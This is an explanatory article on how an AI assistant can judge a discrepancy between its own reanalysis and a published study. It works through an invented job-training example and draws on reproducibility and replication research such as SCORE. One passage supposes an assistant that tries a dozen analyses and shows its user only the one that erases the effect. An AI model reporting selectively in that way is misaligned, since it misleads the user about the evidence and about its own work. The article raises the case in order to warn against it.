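# What an AI assistant should do when it finds a flaw in a published study

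## Published findings and how they are checked

Most scientific findings reach readers through journals. Most journals print a paper only after peer review, in which other researchers in the field read the manuscript and advise the editor whether to accept it. A reader of a peer-reviewed paper can assume that a few qualified people thought it sound, but those people rarely repeat the calculations, so their approval is a weaker assurance than it may seem.

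An AI assistant, meaning a language model that works for a user, can repeat a study's analysis if it has tools for running code and the user provides the data along with the paper. Sometimes its reanalysis contradicts the paper. The user, who may be a student, an official deciding whether to fund a programme, or one of the paper's authors, then has a reviewed result from experts and a conflicting one from software that may have misread a column heading. Such conflicts will probably become common. Kaurov and Oreskes, in *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*, expect a machine audit of the whole literature to find some fraud and many more ordinary errors, and they expect disinformation campaigns to exploit the results.

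### An example, and the statistics needed to read it

In an invented example, economists compare the weekly earnings of workers who took a training programme with those of workers who did not, 2,000 people in all. They report in a peer-reviewed journal that training raised earnings by $24 a week. A user gives an assistant the paper and its data. The assistant reanalyses the data and estimates a gain of $6 a week.

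| | Published paper | Assistant's reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated gain in weekly earnings | $24 | $6 |
| Standard error | $8 | $8 |
| 95% confidence interval | $8 to $40 | −$10 to $22 |
| p-value | about 0.003 | about 0.45 |

The estimated gain is the effect size, or how big a difference the programme made. Researchers often express effect sizes in standard deviations, commonly as Cohen's d, to compare studies that use different units. In a plain comparison of two groups of 1,000, the standard error equals the standard deviation of individual earnings times √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000). A standard error of $8 therefore implies a standard deviation of about $179, so a gain of $24 is a d of 0.13 and a gain of $6 is a d of 0.03. Both are small by the standards of most fields, though $24 a week may matter a good deal to someone on low pay.

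The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the economists repeated the study with new samples of 2,000 workers. They use it to calculate the confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the assumptions behind the analysis hold, intervals calculated this way will contain the true effect in 95% of such repetitions.

Wasserstein and Lazar, in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, give the definition of a p-value that the American Statistical Association approved in 2016. Informally, it is the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. The model usually includes a null hypothesis, here that training makes no difference to earnings. If that were true, a gap in either direction at least as large as the economists' $24, which is three standard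 errors from zero, would turn up about three times in a thousand. A gap at least as large as the assistant's $6, which is three quarters of a standard error from zero, would turn up nearly half the time.

Many researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p falls below 0.05. By that convention the economists' result is significant and the assistant's is not, but the reanalysis does not show that the programme is useless. Wasserstein and Lazar point out that a large p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis, because many other hypotheses may fit the data as well or better. The assistant's interval extends to $22, so its analysis is compatible with a gain nearly as large as the published one. Nor does the economists' p-value of 0.003 mean that the programme has a 0.3% chance of being worthless, because a p-value describes the data under an assumed hypothesis and does not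 give the probability that the hypothesis is true.

Both analyses in the example use the same workers, so any luck in who was sampled affected both estimates. The $18 gap between them exists because the assistant did something that the economists did not do, or the reverse. The standard errors in the table do not measure differences of that kind, so a user can learn very little about which analysis to believe from the fact that the two confidence intervals overlap. If the estimates had come from two separate groups of workers, the gap would have a standard error of about $11 (the square root of 8² + 8²), and luck in who ended up in which sample could plausibly explain it.

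Wasserstein and Lazar also warn against selective reporting. If someone runs many analyses and reports only some of them, chosen for their p-values, those p-values are close to uninterpretable. Critics usually direct this warning at researchers who hunt for significance, but it applies equally to an assistant that tried a dozen versions of the analysis and showed its user only the one that made the effect disappear.

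### Reproducibility, robustness and replicability

Scientists have used terms such as "reproducibility" and "replication" loosely. For example, the Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit that runs large checks of published research, once gave the name "Reproducibility projects" to work that most people would call replication. Its *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) sets out the definitions it now follows.

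To test reproducibility, researchers repeat the same analysis on the same data, for instance by running the economists' own code on the file of 2,000 workers to see whether they get $24. To test robustness, they keep the data and the question but use a different analysis that a competent researcher could justify, such as one that treats workers with missing earnings records differently. To test replicability, they study the same question with independent data. For example, a second team might study new workers in another city to see whether their earnings rise too.

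A finding can pass one test and fail another. An editor at *Psychological Science* wrote in Social Science Space that incorrect and even harmful research can be perfectly reproducible. For example, if the economists' code counts some untrained workers as trained, it will still produce $24 every time someone runs it.

Robustness has to be tested separately because researchers can analyse one dataset in "different justifiable ways" to answer one question (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). Their study belongs to SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers put social and behavioural findings through all three kinds of test. For each of 100 papers, at least five independent analysts took the original data and question and made their own choices about the analysis (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration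 Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). A reanalysis matched the original on the strict standard if it came within 0.05 in Cohen's d, and on the loose standard if it came within 0.20. The two estimates in the training example differ by a d of about 0.10, so they disagree on the strict standard but agree on the loose one, even though one is significant and the other is far from significant.

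The meaning of the assistant's $6 figure therefore depends on how the assistant calculated it. If it followed the economists' published steps, it has failed to reproduce their result. If it made its own choices, it has learned something about how robust the result is, and the economists' analysis may still yield exactly $24.

### What peer reviewers look at

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, defines peer review as the critical assessment of manuscripts by experts who are usually not on the editorial staff (*Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*). *Peer review of clinical and translational research manuscripts* (Schulte, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024), a guide by sixteen statisticians, lists what a reviewer of the statistics should examine. The reviewer should check whether the design suits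 the question, how the subjects were chosen, and whether they resemble the people the conclusions are about. The reviewer should also check how the outcome was measured, how missing records were handled, whether the method of analysis fits the kind of data, and whether the conclusions follow. According to the guide, the quality and depth of statistical review vary greatly, even within one journal, and few journals retain biostatisticians to do it.

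A good reviewer can answer all of those questions without seeing the data, and usually doesn't have access to it. *Journal policies and editors' opinions on peer review* surveyed 322 editors in ecology, economics, medicine, physics and psychology, and included questions about sharing data and code after publication. Of the editors who answered, 57% said that their journal encouraged authors to share data but didn't require it, and 12% said that it required authors to deposit data in a trusted repository. For code, 7% reported such a requirement. Of the 210 editors who gave a clear view on whether reviewers should be able to ask for raw data, 95% would support such a request, although few would make acceptance depend on it.

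Reviewers seldom ask for data or code. *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US* reports interviews in which most participants with reviewing experience said they did not request either unless the conference required it. They read the methods section and asked the authors questions if it was unclear.

Even when authors supply code, reviewers tend not to check it, mainly because they lack time. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026), which proposes putting code at the centre of reviewing, argues that reviewers rarely have the hours to rebuild the software environment, rerun the analyses and compare every reported number. In *Reproducibility and replicability in research* (Chakravorti, Koneru and Rajtmajer, 2025), a survey of 452 professors, one engineer in India admitted being unwilling to run the code when reviewing under time pressure.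 *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) examined 48 reviews of 16 submissions that came with code. Two reviews mentioned the code, and only to express appreciation for the effort. The sample is small, and the paper describes it as incomplete and tilted towards certain topics, but the result fits what reviewers in the other studies report about themselves.

The neglect matters because some errors exist only in the code, where a reviewer who reads only the manuscript won't see them. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) describes a report by Chen and colleagues, who reproduced a 2018 paper by Christensen and Timmins. The original study's code set a variable for colour to zero both for people listed as white in the raw data and for people listed as "other". When Chen and colleagues corrected the line, the main findings changed significantly.

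*Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports what came to light when the journal *Anaesthesia* spent nine months requesting the patient-level data and statistical code behind the randomised trials it sent out for review. Of the 68 trials in the final count, 59 came with data and 24 with full code. For six trials (9%), authors reported errors in their own manuscripts before anyone had looked at the files they sent. Bramley did not check whether the files reproduced the reported results, so the 9% covers only trials whose authors noticed errors and chose to admit them, knowing that someone might look.

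The *Psychological Science* editor now recomputes papers' results from the authors' data. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports that some other journals have set up dedicated reproducibility reviews, often as a last step after acceptance. The team behind that paper tried an AI version on 36 papers before a conference published them. They let each paper's authors answer every concern, because authors often know relevant details that aren't in the text. An assistant working alone with a user can't get the authors' answers this way. For older work, it may not have the data either. SCORE's researchers found data for only 24% of 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018, though journals have tightened their rules since.

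So the reviewers of the training study probably asked whether the untrained workers were a fair comparison group and whether the sample was large enough, but probably did not check whether the data file produces the $24 figure. The journal's acceptance is therefore some evidence that the study's design is sound, but little evidence that its arithmetic is correct. The arithmetic is also what an assistant with the data can check most directly.

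### What happens when someone finds an error later

After a paper is published, the response to a complaint depends on the kind of problem. ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control* calls for a published correction when there is an error of fact, but it does not count matters of debate or evolving methods as errors. A critic who would have analysed the data differently should write a letter to the editor, post a comment or publish a new paper.

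The remedy for an error of fact depends on how much it affects the findings. A coding error or miscalculation can make numbers wrong throughout an article. If the direction and meaning of the results survive, the journal publishes a correction, posts a new version and archives the old one. If the results and conclusions do not survive, the journal may retract the paper, publicly declaring that readers should no longer rely on it. Under ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*, a retracted paper stays available, with a clear label and a notice explaining the reason. Retraction can suggest fraud, so ICMJE offers a gentler form for honest mistakes. If the underlying science still looks valid and the revised paper passes further review, the journal can retract the original and republish the corrected version in its place.

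Editors often cannot tell at first which case they have. They can publish an expression of concern, a notice warning readers of a possible problem. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* summarises 2025 guidance on these notices from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals. Under the guidance, an editor should publish one when the concerns are substantial and credible but there is not yet enough information to decide whether to correct or retract, or when an investigation will take several months. The matter may end with no change, with a correction or retraction, or with the concern unresolved, in which case the notice can stay up permanently. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* gives a typical reason why a concern stays unresolved: the data existed at publication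 but have since gone missing.

This process is slow. COPE tells editors to act as soon as possible but sets no deadline. Andrew Grey, a University of Auckland researcher who has exposed many unreliable papers, complained to Retraction Watch that a notice can take many months to appear even after the journal has decided to retract. For papers more than about ten years old, ICMJE lets editors decide that a correction is not warranted, since the authors or data may be unavailable. A user who has to act on the $24 this month cannot wait for the journal.

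The procedures also require the person complaining to know what kind of problem they have. If a coding slip produced the $24, the corrected figure would overturn the paper's main result, and retraction with republication would be the natural remedy. If the economists and the assistant each made a defensible choice, the journal has nothing to correct, and if the assistant misread the file, a complaint would only waste the economists' time. Before anyone writes to an editor, someone has to work out whether the gap between $24 and $6 comes from a flaw in the paper, how likely that is given that both economists and assistants make mistakes, and who besides the user should be told.

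## What counts as a flaw in a study

A flaw is a mistake in the study itself. When an assistant calculates $6 from the same data the economists used to get $24, a flaw is only one kind of explanation. The table lists seven ways the gap could have arisen, each with invented details.

| Explanation | What happened in the training study | Is the study flawed? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant made a mistake | Training records and earnings records are in separate files. The assistant joined them by row number, but the files list workers in the same order only for the first 500 rows, so it gave the other 1,500 workers someone else's earnings. | No |
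| Data are missing | Before the programme, the trained workers earned $18 a week less than the others. The economists adjusted for this with tax records that they could not share. | No |
| The paper describes its method incompletely | The file has one column for basic pay and one for pay with overtime. The economists used overtime pay without saying so, and the assistant used basic pay. | No |
| The two analyses make different, defensible choices | Some workers, slightly more of them trained than untrained, have no earnings record for the week in question. The economists filled in each worker's last known earnings. The assistant assumed these workers had no job and entered zero. | No |
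| The paper has an error that leaves its conclusion standing | The economists' code counted 40 workers twice. Without the duplicates the estimate is $21. | Yes |
| The paper has a conclusion-changing error | The code counted 100 well-paid supervisors as trained, although none of them took the programme. With that line corrected, the estimate is $6. | Yes |
| Someone committed misconduct | One of the economists recoded the supervisors on purpose, to get a publishable result. | Yes |

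Several of these can be true at once. The duplicated workers are a real error, but they explain only $3 of the $18 gap. An assistant that stops looking after finding them will blame the economists for a gap that mostly has another cause.

### Mistakes by the assistant, missing data and incomplete descriptions

The assistant's own work is the easiest thing to check. The assistant can redo the analysis from scratch and see whether it still gets $6. It can also check common sources of error, such as units, joins between files and codes for missing values. In the table's example, comparing worker IDs across the two files would show the mismatch from row 501 onwards.

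If the gap remains, the assistant should check whether the file contains every variable and group of workers the paper mentions. If the paper adjusts for earlier earnings and the file has no column for them, the assistant has not run the economists' analysis and cannot tell whether $24 is right.

If nothing is missing, the assistant should look for places where the methods section allows more than one reading, and try each. If switching to pay with overtime produces the $24, the paper's description was incomplete, but its result reproduces. Anyone who tries enough readings may hit $24 by luck. A chance match is unlikely if the same reading also reproduces the paper's other numbers, and the authors' code, if they have shared it, usually settles the question.

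An experiment from April 2026 suggests how often discrepancies have these causes. The researchers took 48 papers from economics and political science journals. The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published social science, had already verified that all 48 had reproducible results. An AI model turned each paper into a structured description of its methods. AI agents then had to rebuild the paper's tables from that description and the original data, without seeing the paper, its code or its results. The researchers tested seven combinations of a language model and the software that lets it work as an agent. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose developers have since released newer models.

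Depending on the combination, between 78% and 91% of the agents' coefficients (the estimated effects) had the same sign as in the paper. Always guessing "positive" would have matched 68%. Over 80% of the coefficients fell inside the paper's 95% confidence interval with the best combination, and more than half did with the worst. These shares leave out the coefficients that the agents failed to produce, 18% on average. Even the best combinations reproduced only slightly more than a fifth of the tables almost exactly, meaning that the average cell was within 2% of the original. The agents did no worse on five papers published after their training data ended than on five published before, so they probably weren't reproducing memorized results, although ten papers are too few to be sure.

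All 48 papers had already passed a reproducibility check, so very few of these discrepancies can have come from published numbers that did not follow from the data. The researchers had an AI compare the original code with the rebuilt code for every table that came out badly, and it traced more than three quarters of the divergences to a specific cause. The largest group came from incomplete or inaccurate descriptions of the code in the papers. The researchers call this group "original errors", though it includes gaps in the descriptions of methods as well as mistakes. The second largest group came from mistakes by the agents, which made up a fairly small share of the total when the strongest agents were used. Missing data and faults in the structured descriptions accounted for most of the rest. Because an AI did the tracing, the ranking of causes is more trustworthy than any exact share would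 be.

Some of the gaps were tiny. One paper omitted the codes its data used for party affiliation. One agent assumed that 100 meant Democrat, but the right code was 200, which another agent guessed. A second paper omitted the codes for supporting the Democrats. A third reported an F-statistic, a standard test statistic with several versions, without specifying which one. One agent used the default in its software library. Another worked out that it was probably the Kleibergen–Paap version, rebuilt it by hand and came much closer to the published figure. The agents that guessed wrong had made reasonable assumptions and had no warning that they were false.

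An agent's results can also vary from one run to the next. When the researchers ran two of the agents three times each on 20 papers, the overall grade for a table rarely changed much, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between runs. If "significantly" means 1.96 of the paper's standard errors, the threshold the researchers used elsewhere, then two runs by the same assistant in the training example would have to differ by about $16 to count, which is nearly as much as the assistant's estimate differs from the economists'. Some of the variation may be trivial, such as one run using dollars and another using cents, since mix-ups of that sort caused most of the agents' large misses. Even so, an assistant should run its analysis at least twice before it says anything about the paper.

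People have similar trouble without the code. In *The reliability of replications* (2025), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues asked 85 teams to reproduce the numbers in a single study of immigration and policy preferences. Some teams got the original code and others only a description of the method and results. The share of reproduced results that had the same sign as the original and fell on the same side of the significance threshold was 95.7% with the code and 89.3% without it. The share that matched to the second decimal place fell from 76.9% to 48.1%. Breznau and colleagues found that the failures came from both mistakes and differences in procedure, and that even after they had dealt with the mistakes, only the teams with code succeeded reliably. So if an assistant without the code fails to get $24, that is very weak evidence that the economists made a mistake.

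### Choices that competent analysts make differently

Once the assistant can reproduce the economists' $24 by following their steps, it can find the step that makes their figure differ from its own. It can then ask whether a competent researcher who had not seen either result might have had a good reason to take that step. Filling a gap with a worker's last known earnings is sensible if most people without a record still had their jobs, while entering zero is sensible if a missing record usually means unemployment. If later records show that nearly all of these workers were employed throughout, entering zero, as the assistant did, is no longer a defensible choice but a mistake.

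Methodologists call such decisions researcher degrees of freedom. *Exploring the multiverse of analysis options for the alcohol Stroop*, a psychology paper about one laboratory test, describes them as often defensible but arbitrary, and gives examples such as when to stop collecting data and what to do with outliers. These decisions can greatly affect a study's results. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. To remove the usual temptations to seek a particular result, the organisers had teams submit their plans before running them and made everyone who finished a co-author, whatever they found.

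The teams produced 1,253 usable statistical models, no two of them identical. A little over half of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 16.9% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration. Of the 89 conclusions in total, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 were that the data could not test it. The organisers coded 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, along with the teams' expertise and prior beliefs, but these accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the estimates.

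That result shows how much honest analysts can disagree, but it probably overstates how much they usually do. The hypothesis was so loose that each team had to decide what it meant, and a comparison of countries involves many more choices than a simple experiment does. Not all of the variation was defensible, either. The organisers checked every team's code, and some teams changed their results or conclusions after learning of coding mistakes or of models that did not match their plans. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, identify three pitfalls that contributed to the variability in studies of this kind and suggest ways to avoid them.

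SCORE's robustness study is a better guide to ordinary papers, because it covered a sample of 100 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Aczel and colleagues collected 504 reanalyses from 457 analysts. Only 34% of the effect sizes were within 0.05 (Cohen's d) of the original, and 57% were within 0.20. Conclusions matched the original more often than effect sizes did. In 74% of the reanalyses, the analyst reached the same conclusion as the original study, in 24% they found no effect or nothing conclusive, and in 2% they found the opposite.

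An assistant that gets a small positive estimate where the paper has a large one is disagreeing in the most common way. Reanalysts tended to find smaller effects than the papers reported, with a median d of 0.35 against 0.43. Aczel and colleagues could not tell whether the original authors leaned towards large effects, the reanalysts towards small ones, or both. Reanalysts who rated themselves as more expert agreed with the papers no more often than the rest. The type of study did seem to matter. All of a study's reanalysts upheld its claim for nearly half of the experiments, but for less than a third of the observational studies. The training study would be observational if workers chose whether to enrol.

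If only some reasonable analyses support a result, whether it counts as flawed depends on how much agreement we require. If every analyst must support it, 66 of the 100 claims were flawed, but if a majority is enough, only 20 were. Under the unanimity rule, a claim can become flawed just because more people analyze it. If each analyst independently had a 74% chance of reaching the published conclusion, five analysts would all reach it only 22% of the time (0.74⁵), and ten would all reach it about 5% of the time.

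The Max Planck Institute's *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study* (2026), a statement about the SCORE study, instead treats objectivity as showing readers the range of plausible analyses rather than finding a single true one. That suggests judging the economists' number separately from what they say about it. If they filled the gaps in a reasonable way, $24 is one of several correct answers. But if an equally reasonable method gives $6, the data don't support saying "training raises earnings" without qualification. The assistant can fairly call the result fragile and the claim overconfident, but it should not call the $24 an error.

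It would be a flaw if the economists had run the analysis both ways and published only the version that worked, which is the selective reporting that Wasserstein and Lazar warn about. It would also be a flaw if they had written that their result does not depend on how they treat missing records, when it does.

If half of the reasonable analyses find no clear benefit, an official deciding whether to fund the programme should be equally wary whether or not anyone made a mistake. Whether the study counts as flawed still matters to the journal, which has to decide if there is anything to correct, and to the economists, who don't deserve to be accused of a blunder for making a choice that many of their colleagues would have made.

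### Errors that do and do not change the conclusion

Researchers can give reasons for a choice, but they have none for an error such as counting 40 workers twice, and they will usually abandon it as soon as they see it. To find out whether an error matters, the assistant should correct only that error and check whether the paper's main claim still holds. If it also enters zeros for the missing records while removing the duplicates, it will get a low number and won't be able to tell how the duplicates affected the result.

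Without the duplicates, the estimate is $21 and the confidence interval runs from about $5 to $37. This small correction doesn't overturn a claim that training raises earnings, but it does overturn a claim that training pays for itself if that requires a gain of $22 a week. The assistant should therefore write down the paper's main claim before running the corrected analysis, so that it can't pick a claim afterwards to suit the result.

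The immigration study described above contains a harmless error. It reports that 28.5% of conclusions, or 23 of 89, supported the hypothesis. But 23 of 89 is 25.8%, and the three printed shares add up to more than 100%. Someone probably swapped two digits. An assistant could correctly identify this error without any data, but the error doesn't weaken the finding that teams disagreed.

A more serious case involves a well-known chatbot experiment. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported that 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory talked with GPT-4 Turbo, and that the conversations reduced their belief by about 20%, an effect that remained two months later. In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern. According to a summary from the journal's publisher (Phelan, *Editorial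 Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*), the authors had learned of inconsistencies that made some of the paper's values hard to reproduce. They investigated and found that the published analysis code screened participants by different criteria from those described in the paper, and that a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public data file.

Costello and colleagues went back to the raw data and sent *Science* a corrected analysis. They reported that its results matched the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The journal began its own evaluation. Costello told Retraction Watch, for its article *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that none of the conclusions would change. On 29 September 2026, they added corrected data to the study's public archive. The corrected files contain 2,094 participants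 who passed the screening, 2,044 of whom had complete measurements of belief before and after the conversation. The estimated reduction in belief is still about 20%.

Most of the evidence that the conclusion survived comes from the authors, who have an obvious interest in that outcome. But Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had obtained the paper's results in two independent experiments. In the terms used here, this is evidence of replicability. It makes it more likely that such conversations do reduce belief, but it cannot show whether the numbers in the 2024 paper were right.

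An assistant that reanalysed the public file in 2025 would probably have failed to match some of the published values. It would have been correct to tell its user that something was wrong with the data or the code. If it had also said that the chatbot did not work, it would have been wrong, by the authors' account. It could not have settled the question by itself, because the correction depended on raw data that only the authors had at the time.

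The same procedure identifies errors that change a study's conclusion. If the assistant moves the 100 supervisors to the untrained group, changes nothing else and gets an estimate of $6, the economists no longer have good evidence that training raises earnings, though the correction does not prove that the programme is useless. A real example is the race variable in Christensen and Timmins's study, where correcting one line of code changed the main findings.

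### Misconduct

Misconduct differs from error in what the person knew or intended, which a data file rarely shows. If one of the economists had deliberately coded the supervisors as trained, the file, the code and the corrected estimate would be the same as if a research assistant had done it by accident. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs other evidence, such as earlier versions of the file, emails, or a series of similar apparent errors in the same person's papers that all favour the hypothesis. An assistant with a paper and a dataset cannot demand such material the way a university or journal can.

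A discrepancy is not a reliable sign of fraud, because honest researchers often leave visible inconsistencies, as the chatbot study shows. Invented data can also reproduce perfectly. When the assistant finds the supervisors in the wrong group, it can say which line of code put them there and how the estimate changes when they are moved, but it has no grounds for saying why someone wrote the line that way.

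## How often published findings fail a check

Some of the seven explanations for the gap between $24 and $6 are much more common than others. An assistant can allow for this by starting from a base rate, the share of comparable papers that have the problem. Each kind of check has its own base rate. The best-known one is that about half of social science findings fail to replicate, but it would mislead an assistant that used it to judge whether the economists had made a mistake with their data.

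### Tests on new data

The figure of one half has good support. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Every claim was a positive result, meaning the original researchers had found an effect. The replicators collected new data for 98 papers, and for the other 66 they used existing data that the original researchers had not analysed. They used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed their plans in advance. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the published one.

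By the most common criterion, a replication succeeds if its result is statistically significant and shows the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 151 of the claims (55.1%) replicated. Some papers contributed many claims, so Tyner and colleagues also weighted the results to make each paper count once. This gave a replication rate of 49.3% (confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%). With the same weighting, about 40% of papers showed no significant effect in the new data, and about 10% showed a significant effect with the opposite pattern.

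The effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation (Pearson's r) of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Pearson's r is 0 when two variables are unrelated and 1 or −1 when their relationship is perfectly linear. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one variable that the other accounts for, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%.

The share of findings that replicate depends heavily on the criterion. Tyner and colleagues tried thirteen criteria and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Suppose economists estimate that training raises earnings by $24 a week, and a second team studies 10,000 new workers and estimates $10, with a confidence interval from $3 to $17. The finding replicates on the usual criterion because the new estimate is positive and significant. It also replicates on the most lenient criterion, which pools the old and new results, because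 the pooled estimate is about $12 and clearly above zero. It fails on the strictest, which requires the new interval to include the original estimate. An official who only wants to know whether training helps can be fairly content with this result, but it falls short for one who needs a gain of $22 a week.

### How a sound study can fail to replicate

The economists could have done everything correctly and still have published a result that nobody can repeat. So even if half of studies do not replicate, that doesn't mean this paper has a 50% chance of containing an error.

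Researchers whose finding fails a check may have been unlucky. If a programme has no effect at all, about one honest study in twenty will still find p below 0.05, and journals publish significant results far more readily than null ones. Tyner and colleagues examined all the claims in a subsample of 200 papers and estimated that about 90% of the 3,066 claims were statistically significant.

The same preference for significant results exaggerates effects that are real. Suppose training raises earnings by $12 a week, and many teams run studies like the economists', each with a standard error of $8. An estimate has to reach about $15.70 to be significant, so every team that finds a significant gain has overestimated it. About a third of the teams will find one, and their estimates will average about $21. If journals publish only those, readers will see correctly calculated results that average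 nearly twice the true effect. Anyone who repeats one of these studies at the same scale will have only about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant gain.

Using larger samples in replications reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The median sample in SCORE's replications was 545, compared with 206 in the originals. In a simple study of 545 people, a researcher is practically certain to detect a correlation of 0.25 but has only about a 65% chance of detecting one of 0.10. If the true effects were typically as small as the replications suggest, the replicators missed real effects in some of the failed replications.

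A finding can also fail to replicate because circumstances have changed. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it today has to choose between Obama, the current president and the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on a theory that may be wrong. Similarly, a training programme might raise earnings in a city short of workers but do nothing during a recession. Mistakes by the replicators can also cause a replication to fail.

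A study can also replicate and still be flawed. If ambitious workers are more likely to enrol in the training, the trained group will earn more in every city where someone runs the study, whether or not the training helps. So the replication rate can help a user who asks whether the finding would hold up somewhere new, but it is weak evidence about whether the economists' code put 100 supervisors in the wrong group.

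### Repeating the analysis, and reading the code

Reproducibility figures come closer to answering that question. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues report SCORE's work on a sample of 600 papers from the same ten years. Most had no data available, and the researchers tested 143. They rated 53.6% of these as precisely reproducible and 73.5% as at least approximately reproducible, which allowed effects to differ by up to 15% and p-values by up to 0.05. When several teams had tried to reproduce the same claim, the researchers kept the attempt that came closest, which favoured higher rates.

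Reproduction rates depended on what the authors had shared. According to the Center for Open Science, 91% of papers with both data and code reproduced at least approximately, and 77% precisely. When analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, such as census files, the rates were 38% and 11%. For papers with data but no code, they were roughly 73% and 43%. An assistant with the economists' file but not their code should therefore expect to fail to reproduce at least one of their numbers exactly more often than not, whoever is at fault.

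The missing data also make it easy to quote a misleading figure. SCORE's analysts could confirm the results of only 17.5% of all 600 papers. That is a fair estimate of how much of the literature an outsider can verify, but the other 82.5% don't necessarily contain errors.

These rates don't include errors that someone can find only by reading the code. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Institute for Replication had teams read the code for 110 articles published in 2022 and 2023 in twelve leading journals, all of which require authors to share data and code. The teams reproduced 85% of the published results and found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, 26% in economics and 16% in political science.

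The worst of these errors resemble the invented ones in the training study. They include large numbers of duplicated observations and a main treatment variable mislabeled for many or even all observations. Other authors used a different statistical model from the one their article described.

A quarter is probably an underestimate for these 110 papers. The teams may have missed errors, and they often could not check for mistakes in data cleaning, because only about 30% of the papers came with both the raw data and the cleaning code. Error rates may well be higher in journals that do not ask for code. For a recent article in a leading economics journal, though, one in four is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that the code contains some error. The chance of an error that changes a conclusion must be lower, since Brodeur and colleagues report that not all the errors affected conclusions.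 They describe "several significant errors" but do not give a rate for them.

### Changing the analysis

Brodeur and colleagues' teams also varied the analyses in ways they considered reasonable. Of the estimates that were significant in the original articles, 72% stayed significant and kept their direction. Aczel and colleagues found a similar figure, 74%, in SCORE's robustness study, but theirs is a share of analysts' overall conclusions, while the 72% is a share of individual estimates, of which one article may contain dozens.

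Aczel and colleagues' reanalysts tended to find smaller effects than the published ones, while the median estimate in the Institute for Replication's project was 99% of the published size. One likely reason for the difference is that the institute's teams had the authors' code and could change one part at a time, which tends to keep results close to the original.

Significant estimates survived some changes more often than others. When the teams changed how they measured the main explanatory variable, 78% survived. When they changed the sample, for example by excluding outliers, 64% did. When they changed how they measured the outcome, only 45% did, though that figure comes from just 96 estimates, all in economics. The outcome in the training study is weekly earnings, and the assistant changed it for some workers by entering zero where their records were missing. If that choice accounts for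 the lower estimate, the economists' result depends on how the outcome is measured, as more than half of those 96 estimates did.

When some of the institute's teams added new data, 87% of the significant estimates survived. This is compatible with SCORE's much lower replication rate, because the added data were often something like a more recent wave of the survey the original study had used, which is an easier test than a new study. The articles were also newer and came from journals with stricter rules.

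More experienced teams found results to be less robust. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that experience helps people spot weak results. If so, the 72% figure would have been lower if every team had been as skilled as the experienced ones.

### Which studies do better

The field makes little difference to the chance of replicating. The table gives Tyner and colleagues' results, with each paper counted once.

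| Field | Papers tested | Share that replicated | Median r, original | Median r, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Education | 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Differences of this size could easily arise by chance with so few papers. Education looks best, but only 13 of its papers were tested. Tyner and colleagues cite earlier work in preclinical cancer biology with similar results, so the problem is not limited to the social sciences.

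Reproducibility does vary by field. Saunders, in *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)*, quotes SCORE's final figures, in which analysts precisely reproduced 72% of economics papers, 66% of political science papers, and roughly half or fewer of those in psychology and education. Economics has the highest rate of precise reproduction among these fields but the lowest replication rate in the table. An assistant that knows only that a paper is from economics should therefore raise its estimate that the results will reproduce and lower its estimate that they will replicate.

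Journal rules may explain part of this. Analysts precisely reproduced between 65% and 72% of the papers from journals that required authors to share data, and about 40% of those from journals with no such policy. Miske and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. Most of the journals that required sharing were in economics and political science, so the effect of the rules is hard to separate from that of other habits in those fields. The share of the study's 62 journals that required data sharing rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% by mid-2025.

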